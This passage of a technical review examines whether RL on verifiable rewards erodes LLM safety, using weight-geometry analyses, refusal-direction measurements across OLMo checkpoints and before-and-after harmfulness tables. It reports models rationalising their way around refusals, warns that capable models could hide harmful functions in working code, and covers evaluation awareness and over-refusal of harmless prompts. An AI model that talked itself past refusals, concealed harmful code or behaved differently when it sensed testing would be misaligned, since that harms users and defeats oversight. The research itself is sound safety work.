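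The small rotations accounted for most of that improvement. In *ISO*, the model retained most of its reasoning gains when the old singular values were restored and the new singular vectors were kept. Restoring the old vectors and keeping the new values did not produce comparable gains. In a separate two-stage RL run on a vision-language model, a reconstruction that kept both the old input and output subspaces left a median of 87% of the update unexplained. A reconstruction that kept the old singular values but let both sets of singular vectors change left only 1.8% unexplained. Rotations of a few degrees can therefore account for almost everything the model learns during RL.

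Other studies describe RLVR updates as low-rank, meaning that a few components of the weight change produce most of its effect. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, start from an earlier finding that the strongest component of each layer's update, scaled up to the length of the whole update, recovers nearly all of the reasoning gain. They add that this rank-one component accounts for only a small part of the update's squared length.

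The remaining components may matter for other behaviour. In four RLVR models, keeping only the scaled-up component lowered scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, by 3.8 to 4.5 points. Ye and colleagues infer that the remaining components preserve safety, but the scaling could also have lowered the scores, because it greatly enlarges the component that is kept. MMLU scores also fell, by 2.6 to 3.1 points, which suggests that much of the drop was not specific to safety. A fifth model's SafetyBench score rose by 21 points, but its training had also included supervised fine-tuning.

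The strongest component of the weight update may also change during training. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that this component's share of the update grows early in training, particularly with LoRA. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) notes that a component computed separately at each checkpoint may rotate between checkpoints.

Wu and colleagues compared the weight changes of two models trained on mathematics from the same checkpoint, and found that the changes were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues measured, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. A developer therefore can't use an earlier run to predict the direction of the next run's weight changes.

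### Why stable weight matrices do not settle the safety question

A matrix's singular vectors depend only on that matrix, but safety-critical directions depend on every layer of the model because they come from gradients on safety prompts. For one prompt and one token, the gradient for a layer's matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ describes how a change in the layer's output would affect the token's probability.

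If training leaves one layer's matrix unchanged, its singular vectors stay the same. But if training alters a later layer so that δ turns by 45 degrees, the most sensitive direction for the unchanged matrix also turns by 45 degrees. Singular vectors can also move without any change in behaviour. The scrambling test rotated weight matrices and left every answer the same.

A change in the model's confidence can also rotate the safety subspace. Suppose two kinds of harmful request depend on perpendicular directions, and the model refuses the first kind with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.90. The logistic formula used earlier gives these directions Fisher importances of 0.0099 and 0.09, so the leading eigenvector points along the second. If the probability of refusing the first kind falls to 0.80, the first direction's importance rises to 0.16 and the leading eigenvector turns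 90 degrees, although neither underlying direction has moved.

The KL limit, like the KL penalty in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, applies only to the training prompts. If a direction has a curvature of 0.01 on mathematics problems and 100 on harmful requests, moving 0.3 along it adds 0.00045 nats of KL divergence on mathematics and 4.5 nats on harmful requests. When the training prompts are mathematics problems, the limit would barely restrict this step, even though it greatly changes how the model handles harmful requests.

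None of these studies computed a safety Fisher matrix before and after RLVR, so we can only infer whether RLVR's tendency to change weights along low-curvature directions protects safety. It could if safety depends on the same high-curvature directions as general ability, since RLVR would already avoid those. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found makes that shared dependence plausible. But Guo and colleagues found that safety curvature is very low in a model that refuses confidently. Directions that control refusal could therefore have low curvature at the start of training, and RLVR might change the weights along them.

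The first possibility seems somewhat more likely for large, general damage, because RLVR leaves so much of the weight structure intact. That intact structure is little reassurance about a narrow change in refusal, since small weight changes in a few layers could cause one.

*GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) constrains RLVR using geometry computed only at the start. It selects small and non-principal weights, builds a low-rank update from their strongest components, and freezes the rest. A Qwen3 model scored 68.91 on TruthfulQA before mathematical RLVR, 68.85 after RLVR with GeoRA, and 65.65 after RLVR on all the weights. On a Llama model, ordinary LoRA scored slightly higher than GeoRA, at 61.76 compared with 61.61. RLVR can therefore succeed under a fixed constraint, but part of the benefit may come from low-rank training in general. TruthfulQA also doesn't test refusal.

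### How far 3,000 small steps can add up

Suppose each step changes the model's outputs by a KL divergence of 0.0001. This figure is only an illustration. By the first-gate formula, each step can have a Fisher-norm length of √0.0002, or about 0.014. How far the model has moved after 3,000 steps depends on whether the steps point the same way:

| Relation between steps | Total Fisher-norm movement | Quadratic KL estimate |
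|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 42 | 900 nats |
| Independent random directions | 0.8 | 0.3 nats |

These totals assume a constant Fisher matrix. That assumption certainly fails at 900 nats, so the first row shows only that a tight limit on each step still allows very large drift. If the limit applies separately to each of four gradient updates in a training step, the aligned total is four times as large and the random total is twice as large.

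In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path through training, using checkpoints from the DeepScaleR recipe. The line had an R² above 0.7 for more than 70% of weights, and the values clustered near 0.8. For SFT from the same starting model, the R² values centred on about 0.4. The result held across 13 settings, including different model sizes, RL algorithms and learning rates.

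They attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward. When the final answer is correct, training rewards every token in the response, including mistakes that the model later fixed, so individual updates are noisy. Over many steps, the noise tends to cancel, and the most common successful patterns produce a steady drift. Their proof assumes that the model stays close to its starting weights, as do the local approximations behind the Fisher penalties.

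A high R² is weaker evidence of steady movement than it seems, because even a random walk has an average R² of about 0.44 when fitted against time. If each weight follows a constant drift plus independent noise, an R² of 0.8 requires a total drift of only about 1.4 times the typical random displacement. The combined movement would then be about 1.7 times the random-walk figure. In the example, that is 1.3, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 0.9 nats.

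By this rough estimate, the total is much nearer to the random case than to the fully aligned one, but drift becomes more important as training continues. If the same drift and noise persisted for 12,000 steps instead of 3,000, the drift would grow fourfold and the noise only twofold. The combined movement would reach about 4.6, and the quadratic estimate about 11 nats. An estimate that was adequate at step 3,000 could therefore be badly out of date by step 12,000, even if no single step became larger.

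## Safety scores before and after reasoning training

Even small weight changes can alter refusal, so the direct way to test whether RLVR harms safety is to send a model harmful requests before and after training. Cho and colleagues did this in November 2025 and concluded that RLVR maintains safety. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT on written reasoning traces. But the decrease after RLVR came entirely from two runs that started from a mathematics model, which already gave harmful answers to most of the requests. In all three runs that started from a chat model, the share of harmful answers rose slightly.

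### Why rewarding correct answers might leave safety alone

Cho and colleagues support their result with a theorem. They treat an answer as the product of two stages, in which the model picks a path r, meaning a general pattern of reasoning, and then writes the words. Each path has a fixed chance g(r) of giving a correct answer and a fixed chance s(r) of giving a safe one. At the optimum of the RLVR objective, with β as the strength of the KL penalty, the model takes each path with probability

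p*(r) = p_ref(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore only changes how often the model takes each path, in favour of paths that tend to succeed. The resulting change in the safety rate is

E*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov(s, w) / E[w],  with w = exp(g/β)

The covariance and the mean on the right are taken over the reference model's paths. The theorem gives this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof shows the two sides are equal. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

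Suppose half the paths a model takes always succeed and the other half always fail. The successful paths are safe 95% of the time and the failing ones 99%, so the model starts out 97% safe. With β = 1, training raises the share of successful paths to 73%, and safety falls to 96.1%. As β shrinks towards zero, safety approaches 95%. If both kinds of path were 97% safe, training would not change safety at any value of β.

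When safety and success are related, Cho and colleagues bound the change in the safety rate by the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose again that every path either always succeeds or always fails, and that the reference model succeeds with probability p. As β shrinks, the trained model stops taking failing paths and takes each successful one 1/p times as often, so the bound tends to √(1/p − 1). This is uninformative when p is one half or less, because a safety rate cannot change by more than 1 anyway.

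A simpler and tighter limit applies in this case. Training only reassigns the probability 1 − p that was on failing paths, so the safety rate can change by at most 1 − p.

| Success rate before training | χ² bound on the change in safety | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Problems that the model usually fails have the most room for improvement, and they are also the ones for which both limits are weakest.

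### What the theorem does not cover

The more serious gap is that the formula applies to one prompt at a time. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning mathematics can also change its answers to harmful requests. A request for help with a crime has no correct final number to check, and Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task. In that case w is the same for every path, and the formula predicts no change, which would be right for a model that could adjust its answers to each prompt separately.

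If the training set contains only mathematics, many models would score equally well on the training objective but differ completely in what they refuse. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to produce a safe one, so only experiments can show whether it does.

The theorem also describes an optimum that real runs do not reach. For their 7-billion-parameter models, Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001. At that value, the optimal model is an extra factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, more likely to take a path that always succeeds than one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. They also stopped training early, so if their models stayed safe, it could be because training had not changed them much.

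Resetting the reference model, as in the ProRL and DeepSeek-R1-Zero runs, weakens the guarantee further. If each stage reached its optimum, the factor after n stages would be exp(ng/β), the same as in a single stage with β divided by n. A long run with many resets could therefore end much further from the aligned model than a run with the same β and no resets.

### Inside the pooled figures

Cho and colleagues used 1,418 harmful prompts, of which 1,000 came from BeaverTails. They used a classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to judge whether each answer was harmful. The table combines their results for each model, weighting each prompt set by its size. The changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

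| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
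| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The six RLVR changes average about −3.3 points, close to the published −3.2. The models in the first three rows had no chat safety training before RLVR, so their results cannot show whether RLVR preserves it.

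The mathematics model may not have become much safer. After training with REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, the share of its BeaverTails answers judged harmful fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. But the average harmfulness rating given by a second model, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a model that had become worse at answering ordinary requests could look safer.

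The 32-billion-parameter chat model had the largest rise after RLVR. Its rate on BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of about four standard errors, and its average harmfulness rating on the same prompts also rose. On the four smaller prompt sets, the rate changed by no more than 2.5 points. The rise on BeaverTails is not visible in the pooled statistical test, which was only for a rise in the average across all six runs. The test's p-value of 1.000 reflects the large falls in the mathematics model and is not evidence that the chat models were unharmed.

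RLVR still reduced safety much less than SFT from the same 32-billion-parameter model. However, the SFT models also improved far more on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% with OpenThinker and 53.3% with s1.1, but only to 16.7% with RLVR, a gain of one problem. Developers who run thousands of steps of RL hope for gains like those from SFT, and these short runs do not show how much safety would decline if RL produced gains that large.

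### Finding the right baseline for reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026), a broader comparison, seems to contradict the claim that RL preserves safety. It compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models. It grouped the reasoning models by whether they were trained with SFT on reasoning traces, RL, or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers.

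The RL models did worse than the chat models on several measures. Average toxicity in continuations of toxic text was 31.4% for the RL models, compared with 17.7% for the chat models. The rate of stereotyped answers under neutral instructions was 14.4%, compared with 4.9%. The RL models also refused 15.8% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5%. They less often declined to answer questions about events after their training data ended, at 16.7% compared with 24.5%.

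These averages cover different sets of models. The chat average for toxicity includes all five chat models, but only two of them have counterparts in the RL group. Relative to the matching chat models, toxicity rose by about 22 points in the RL group, 18 in the SFT group and 0.3 in the distilled group. The increase was therefore largest in the RL group, although Kini and colleagues describe SFT as causing the largest increase.

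However, the matched chat model was not always the model from which RL started. DeepScaleR, one of the three models in the RL group, started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Kini and colleagues tested separately as a distilled model. Putting the two side by side gives a better estimate of what RL itself changed:

| Measure | Chat model | Distilled model | After RLVR (DeepScaleR) |
|---|---|---|---|
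| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Toxicity, instructed to avoid it | 10.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| Private data leaked, no examples | 97.2% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| Private data leaked after three examples of leaking | 96.3% | 40.0% | 50.5% |

Almost all of the difference in toxicity existed before RL began. RL may have slightly increased stereotyping, and it undid part of the distilled model's advantage on privacy. This evidence comes from one small model, but it is a cleaner test of RLVR than the group averages.

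Kini and colleagues attribute the rise in toxicity to GRPO-style training because DeepCoder-1.5B, which was trained on programming, scored nearly the same as DeepScaleR. But DeepCoder's toxicity of 23.9% is also nearly the same as the distilled model's, so a shared distilled starting point would explain the match equally well. The other two models in the RL group are versions of Qwen3-4B that generate reasoning before answering, and their toxicity was about 27 points higher than the chat version's. All three versions are separate releases, so the gap includes the effects of every difference in their training.

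Kini and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests, the measure closest to the subject here, only on distilled models. The safety score (one minus the attack success rate) fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled ones, but this comparison doesn't involve RL.

### Measuring drift on sensitive prompts

Kini and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence of the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models from the chat model on several kinds of sensitive prompt. The table gives the results in nats under neutral instructions:

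| Prompts | SFT (s1.1) | Distilled | RLVR (DeepScaleR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 294 | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| Ethics questions | 410 | 26.6 | 19.3 |
| Toxic text | 474 | 357 | 346 |

The paper found that the models with the largest divergence also tended to show the sharpest declines on its trustworthiness measures, and it suggests that developers report divergence as a warning sign. The evidence is thin because there is only one model for each kind of training. DeepScaleR is slightly closer to the chat model than the distilled model is, so RL did not increase the distance from the chat model. RL could still have moved the model a long way in another direction, because two models can be equally far from a third and also far from each other.

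A large divergence is also hard to interpret in a reasoning model. If z is the chain of thought and y the final answer, the total splits into two parts:

KL(z and y) = KL(z) + E[ KL(y given z) ]

Long chains of thought can make the first part very large. A difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 350 nats over 3,500 tokens, even if the final answers are equally safe. The second part is therefore worth computing separately when using measured KL to check a frozen Fisher estimate. A small second part doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a changed chain of thought can lead the model to a harmful answer that the aligned model would also have given after the same reasoning.

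### How long chains of thought can weaken refusal

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought itself was responsible for the loss of safety. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train base models for 640 steps on 20,480 mathematics examples. One version of the data had a long chain of thought before each worked solution, and the other had the same problems and solutions with the chains removed.

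They then sent the models the harmful requests in HEx-PHI and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 gave the answer the highest harmfulness score. They also used word patterns to detect self-rationalisation, in which a model talks itself into complying, for example by deciding that the request is "for educational purposes". The results for Qwen3-14B were:

| Model | Responses with self-rationalisation | Attack success rate |
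|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| SFT without chains of thought | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| SFT with chains of thought | 67.3% | 53.7% |

The mathematics was the same in both datasets, so it can't explain the 30-point difference in attack success. The base model often gave a short refusal. After training on long chains of reasoning, the model tended to begin with a warning, find a justification while thinking and then provide the harmful details. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a general habit of working around obstacles, including refusals.

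Across checkpoints of the run with long chains, self-rationalisation and attack success had a correlation of 0.979. Ren and colleagues note that this does not establish a cause, since both could rise for some other reason as training continues. Training without chains raised self-rationalisation fivefold but attack success by only 3.3 points, so justifying phrases alone are not enough to make a model comply.

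The same habit could plausibly develop under RLVR, which rewards a model for trying other approaches until one works. Ren and colleagues could have tested this, because they also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. They report nine scores for that run, covering reasoning, instruction following and truthfulness, but none for harmful requests. The GRPO model also learned less, scoring 19.7% on AIME 2024 against 66.0% after SFT, so even a good safety score would have been hard to compare with the SFT model's.

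The models in this study had no safety training, only the weaker tendency to refuse that they had picked up in pretraining. The result still matters because developers commonly build reasoning models by fine-tuning on long chains of thought before using RL, as ProRL did. If most of the damage happens during SFT, a developer who estimates safety-critical directions on the original chat model is relying on them to stay valid through the more harmful stage as well as through RL. It would probably be better to repair safety after SFT and then estimate the directions.

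### Safety scores from within RL runs

Very few developers publish safety scores from several points in a long RL run. Such scores would also be hard to interpret when a recipe trains on much more than mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a later generation of the OLMo models, describes a reasoning model trained with SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Its post-training data cover instruction following and general conversation as well as mathematics and programming. If the safety of a model trained this way changed, it would be impossible to tell from the scores alone which kind of data was responsible.

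*The Missing Half* (2026) tracks risk during training in an experiment where a model could write harmful code. When the model was rewarded only for working code, the risk score fell quickly and then settled at a low level above zero. When it was also rewarded for following instructions, including those in the system prompt, the score rose during training.

They attribute the fall to how the model misbehaved. It tended to write purely harmful code that did not do what the user had asked, so the code reward discouraged this behaviour. In the theorem's terms, safety and success were positively related under the first reward, and the added reward apparently reversed that relation, so independence failed in both cases. The researchers also warn that a more capable model could hide harmful functions inside working code, in which case the code reward would no longer discourage them.

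### Why a safety score cannot reveal whether directions moved

Safety can fall while the safety-critical directions stay fixed, so a fall does not show that they rotated. For example, if the log-odds of refusing a request always equal one weight, x, then lowering x from 4 to 0 during training cuts the refusal rate from 98% to 50% without changing the safety-critical direction. A penalty or projection based on the original direction would have targeted the right change throughout training.

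A steady score also doesn't show that the directions stayed the same. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are the product of two weights, xy, as can happen when one layer detects harm and a later one turns that signal into a refusal. At x = 1 and y = 4, the log-odds are 4 and the most sensitive direction is (4, 1). If training moves the weights to x = 4 and y = 1, the log-odds are still 4 and the model still refuses 98% of the time, but the most sensitive direction has turned by 62 degrees, to (1, 4). Testing refusal before and after training would not detect this change.

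A safety score can change even when the weights stay the same. Cho and colleagues normally ended each harmful prompt with "Let's think step by step", and removing this line changed the harmfulness scores of their 32-billion-parameter model. Developers who compare checkpoints should therefore keep the prompt format fixed. They should also compute the safety Fisher matrix at each checkpoint they score. None of these studies did, so the 5.8-point rise on BeaverTails after RLVR could have come from the weights moving along the original safety directions, from those directions rotating, or from both.

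## Refusal directions across the training stages of OLMo 2

Researchers can tell whether a direction has moved by measuring it inside the model, but not from safety scores. To do this, they need a checkpoint from every training stage. Few developers release these, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does for its OLMo models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, published in August 2026, Andrey Labunets tracked the refusal direction across five checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

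### What Labunets measured

Labunets recorded activations at the point where the model is about to write the first word of its answer, for 60 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. At each layer, the refusal direction ρ is again the difference between the two mean activations. Four quantities describe it at each checkpoint:

- The cosine similarity with the final checkpoint's direction shows whether the direction has turned.
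- The norm (length) of ρ shows how far apart the two means are.
- The stable rank shows how nearly the harmful prompts share one direction. It comes from a matrix with one row per harmful prompt, holding that prompt's activation minus the harmless mean. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. Singular values of 10, 3 and 3 give 118/100, or 1.18.
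- The causal effect is the fall in the refusal rate when the direction is erased.

The base model rarely refused, and its difference-in-means direction had almost no causal effect. The four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt, and their directions were highly aligned with the final checkpoint's direction across layers. The base model's direction was not highly aligned with it, so the later checkpoints' alignment cannot come only from a difference in topic between the two sets of prompts.

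These four checkpoints all had refusal rates near 100%, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the much smaller causal effect at the SFT checkpoint. The larger effect was present after DPO, before any reinforcement learning.

It is unclear why the effect grew. The norms largely overlap from SFT onwards according to the main text, but grow after SFT according to a figure caption, so a stronger signal may partly explain the increase. Later layers may also have become more responsive to the same signal. Labunets treats the comparison as descriptive because the checkpoints differ in data, objective and number of updates.

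The way models learn to refuse may explain why the direction persists. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same word, most examples push the final activations towards that word. Labunets proves that the stable rank of the first-word targets is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin alike and 8 if eight openings are equally common. In the final OLMo 2 checkpoint, the activation differences had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. Further training with more varied openings raised these ranks and made refusal less dependent on a single direction. Later training that repeats the old refusals, or contains none, would be unlikely to create a new direction.

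### A short RL stage and some reused safety prompts

The technical report *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the RLVR stage of the 1-billion-parameter model made one pass over a mix of school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. Ai2's documentation suggests that another pass over the competition problems followed. This RL stage is brief compared with ProRL's 3,000 steps.

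DPO may have included more safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that none of the sources for the 378,301 DPO preference pairs is labelled as safety data, but some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT. The growth in the direction's causal effect after SFT could therefore come from additional refusal training. Comparing the DPO and final checkpoints isolates the effect of RL better, and neither the direction nor its causal effect changed much between them.

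The RL stage may also have been too mild to test stability. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested recall in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Failures out of 400 fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. If RL changed little else in the model, it is unsurprising that the refusal direction stayed stable.

### Evidence from longer RL runs

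Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for Olmo 3 Think, whose RL stage trains long chains of thought. The closest match concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or a test.

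The directions at the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998, a rotation of less than 4 degrees. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with some sign of evaluation awareness still rose from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% after RL. The effect of steering along the direction grew at every stage in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it fell after the base stage and recovered in the Think model. The near-perfect alignment resembles the OLMo 2 result, but part of it could reflect the wording of the pairs, since there were only 16 and they were similarly worded.

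*AntiPaSTO* (2026) found larger changes in how well an honesty-steering method worked on Olmo 3. On the paper's own scale, the score rose from 1.2 to 6.4 between the DPO and final checkpoints of the Think model, but fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in the ordinary chat version. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), three safety datasets supplied about 5% of the chat version's SFT examples and 18% of its DPO pairs. Comparisons between its training stages therefore have the same problem as those in OLMo 2.

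*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of RL on programming. The model's accuracy at one recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while there was no clear trend in how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could recover the answer. But the researchers refitted the probe at each checkpoint, and a refitted probe can succeed even if the relevant direction has turned. The result is therefore evidence that the information survived, but it doesn't show that an earlier estimate of the direction still worked.

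Activations as a whole change over runs of this length. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the effective number of directions in use in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 model fell steadily during RLVR. A refusal direction could remain stable through such a change, but the brief RL stage of OLMo 2 is poor evidence that it would.

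### Drift during instruction tuning

The refusal direction is much less stable when a chat model trains on new data without refusals. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three chat models for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The direction drifted from its starting orientation in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. The drift was strong in the late layers of every model.

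Their method, ProCon, tries to prevent this. It computes the unit refusal direction r once on the starting model and penalises changes in each training example's component along it:

penalty = α Σ | r·h(now) − r·h(start) |

The sum runs over layers and answer tokens, and α sets the strength. One version applies a moderate penalty throughout. Another applies a strong penalty early and then removes it. The table shows average attack success rates:

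| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProCon throughout | Strong ProCon early | Strong early, with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

Reasoning accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The last column shows results with 1,000 safety examples added. Those examples alone reduced LLaMA-2's rate only to 35.3%.

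These results favour a fixed estimate, at least for supervised training. However, the more effective version stopped using the old direction after the early phase, so its success does not show that the direction was still useful late in training. As with AlignGuard-LoRA, a random-direction control would help show how much of the benefit came from r itself.

The penalty also allows some rotation. If the difference in means keeps its component of 1 along r but gains a perpendicular component of 0.75, its cosine similarity with r falls to 0.8. If the training data are all harmless, the penalty does not directly constrain activations on harmful prompts, which may be why the safety examples helped so much.

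### A different direction after training on safety reasoning

The training method can also determine which refusal direction a model acquires. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models to refuse using three methods: plain SFT, SFT on written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT on safety reasoning.

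Some of the differences may be sampling noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new directions generally had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the originals, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3 models. The drop in similarity between SFT and ORPO in Gemma-2's late layers, from 0.8 to 0.72, is more likely to be real because resampling gave more stable directions in that model.

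The models trained on safety reasoning often wrote a chain of thought before refusing. Because refusal signals can develop during the chain of thought, these models' activations at the end of the prompt may reflect preparation to reason as well as preparation to refuse. ORPO also used 11,179 training prompts, while the other methods used 20,000.

All of these runs started from base models, so none shows an existing direction changing during later reasoning training. A different direction need not mean weaker refusal. On one benchmark, attack success for Qwen3 was 7.4% after plain SFT, 4.3% after safety reasoning and 3.8% after ORPO. A developer who adds safety reasoning after estimating a direction should therefore estimate it again, even if refusal rates look similar.

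### Why the amount of rotation is a poor measure of safety

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SFT with adversarial training, which keeps updating its attack prompts as the model changes. Both runs trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 500 steps. By the end, the largest principal angle from an early reference checkpoint was 53 degrees for SFT and 43 degrees for adversarial training. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time against the SFT model and 25.0% of the time against the adversarially trained one.

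More rotation was therefore not associated with greater robustness. These results do not establish a negative association either, because there was only one run of each kind, and Lan and colleagues chose the reference checkpoints and candidate directions separately for each run.

In the adversarial run, no attack from the fixed set succeeded at steps 50 and 100, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in an over-refusal test. By step 500, it refused 22.8% of them. Between steps 100 and 250, the direction that best controlled refusal while barely changing answers to safe prompts moved from a late layer to the first layer. The effective rank stayed near 1.24, so refusal had not spread over many directions.

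The function of the selected directions also changed. Erasing a refusal direction normally makes a model refuse less, but at step 500, erasing the three leading directions at the selected layer raised refusal of harmless prompts to 96.8%. Helpfulness on ordinary requests also fell sharply, so the erasure may have disrupted the model more generally. A developer monitoring only the angle at one late layer would have missed these changes.

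### From activation directions to weight directions

The penalties and projections in earlier sections mostly act on weights, so their validity depends on how weight changes affect the refusal signal. Let s = r·h be an activation's component along the refusal direction, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the weights. A small weight change Δθ then changes the signal by

Δs ≈ (Jᵀr)·Δθ

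Jᵀr is the weight direction that changes the signal fastest. It differs between prompts, even if they share the same r, and it can rotate during training because J changes.

To connect this to the Fisher matrix, suppose that the log-odds of refusal are a function f(s), and that p is the probability of refusal. Considering only the choice between refusing and complying, and only the weights that produce h, the matrix for one prompt is

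F = p(1 − p) f′(s)² (Jᵀr)(Jᵀr)ᵀ

Even if r is stable, p, f′ and J can change. For example, if s is 2 and f(s) = s, the model refuses 88% of the time, and erasing the signal lowers this to 50%. If later training changes f(s) to 2s, the model refuses 98% of the time, so erasing the signal has a larger effect. But the Fisher matrix shrinks by about a third, because the model is more confident. The OLMo 2 pattern is similar in that the causal effect grew while the direction stayed the same, so we can't tell from that growth whether Fisher importances rose or fell.

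The weight direction can also turn. In the earlier example, the log-odds of refusal were the product xy. Suppose this product also sets the size of an activation along a fixed direction. If the two weights swap values, the activation stays the same, but the most sensitive weight direction turns by 62 degrees. The first weight's Fisher importance falls from 16 times the second's to one sixteenth of the second's, so a penalty frozen before the swap would put the strongest restraint on the weight that now matters less.

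Labunets measured part of this relation in the final OLMo 2 checkpoint by taking one small training step for each prompt and recording how the activations moved. At a middle layer, the main axis of movement had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Weight changes that affect the first word of an answer therefore move activations only partly along the refusal direction.

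When the weights have changed very little, as in the ProRL run, a stable refusal direction is still some evidence about them, because J may have changed little too. Researchers could test this directly, since one backward pass on r·h gives Jᵀr for a prompt. Comparing Jᵀr between the DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 would show whether the weight directions behind the refusal signal were as stable as the signal's direction.

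## Where refusal is decided in reasoning models

Labunets measured the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and Guo and colleagues computed their safety Fisher matrices on fixed refusals. Both choices make sense for an ordinary chat model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes such a model's first few output tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which safety-training gradients concentrate on early positions and leave later ones almost unchanged. But a reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, so its refusals can depend on weights that hardly matter for a short refusal.

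### Resampling the chain of thought

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tests whether the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models, using 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model generated five chains per prompt and five answers per chain. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table shows the average standard deviation of a prompt's scores, first across all its answers and then among answers that share a chain.

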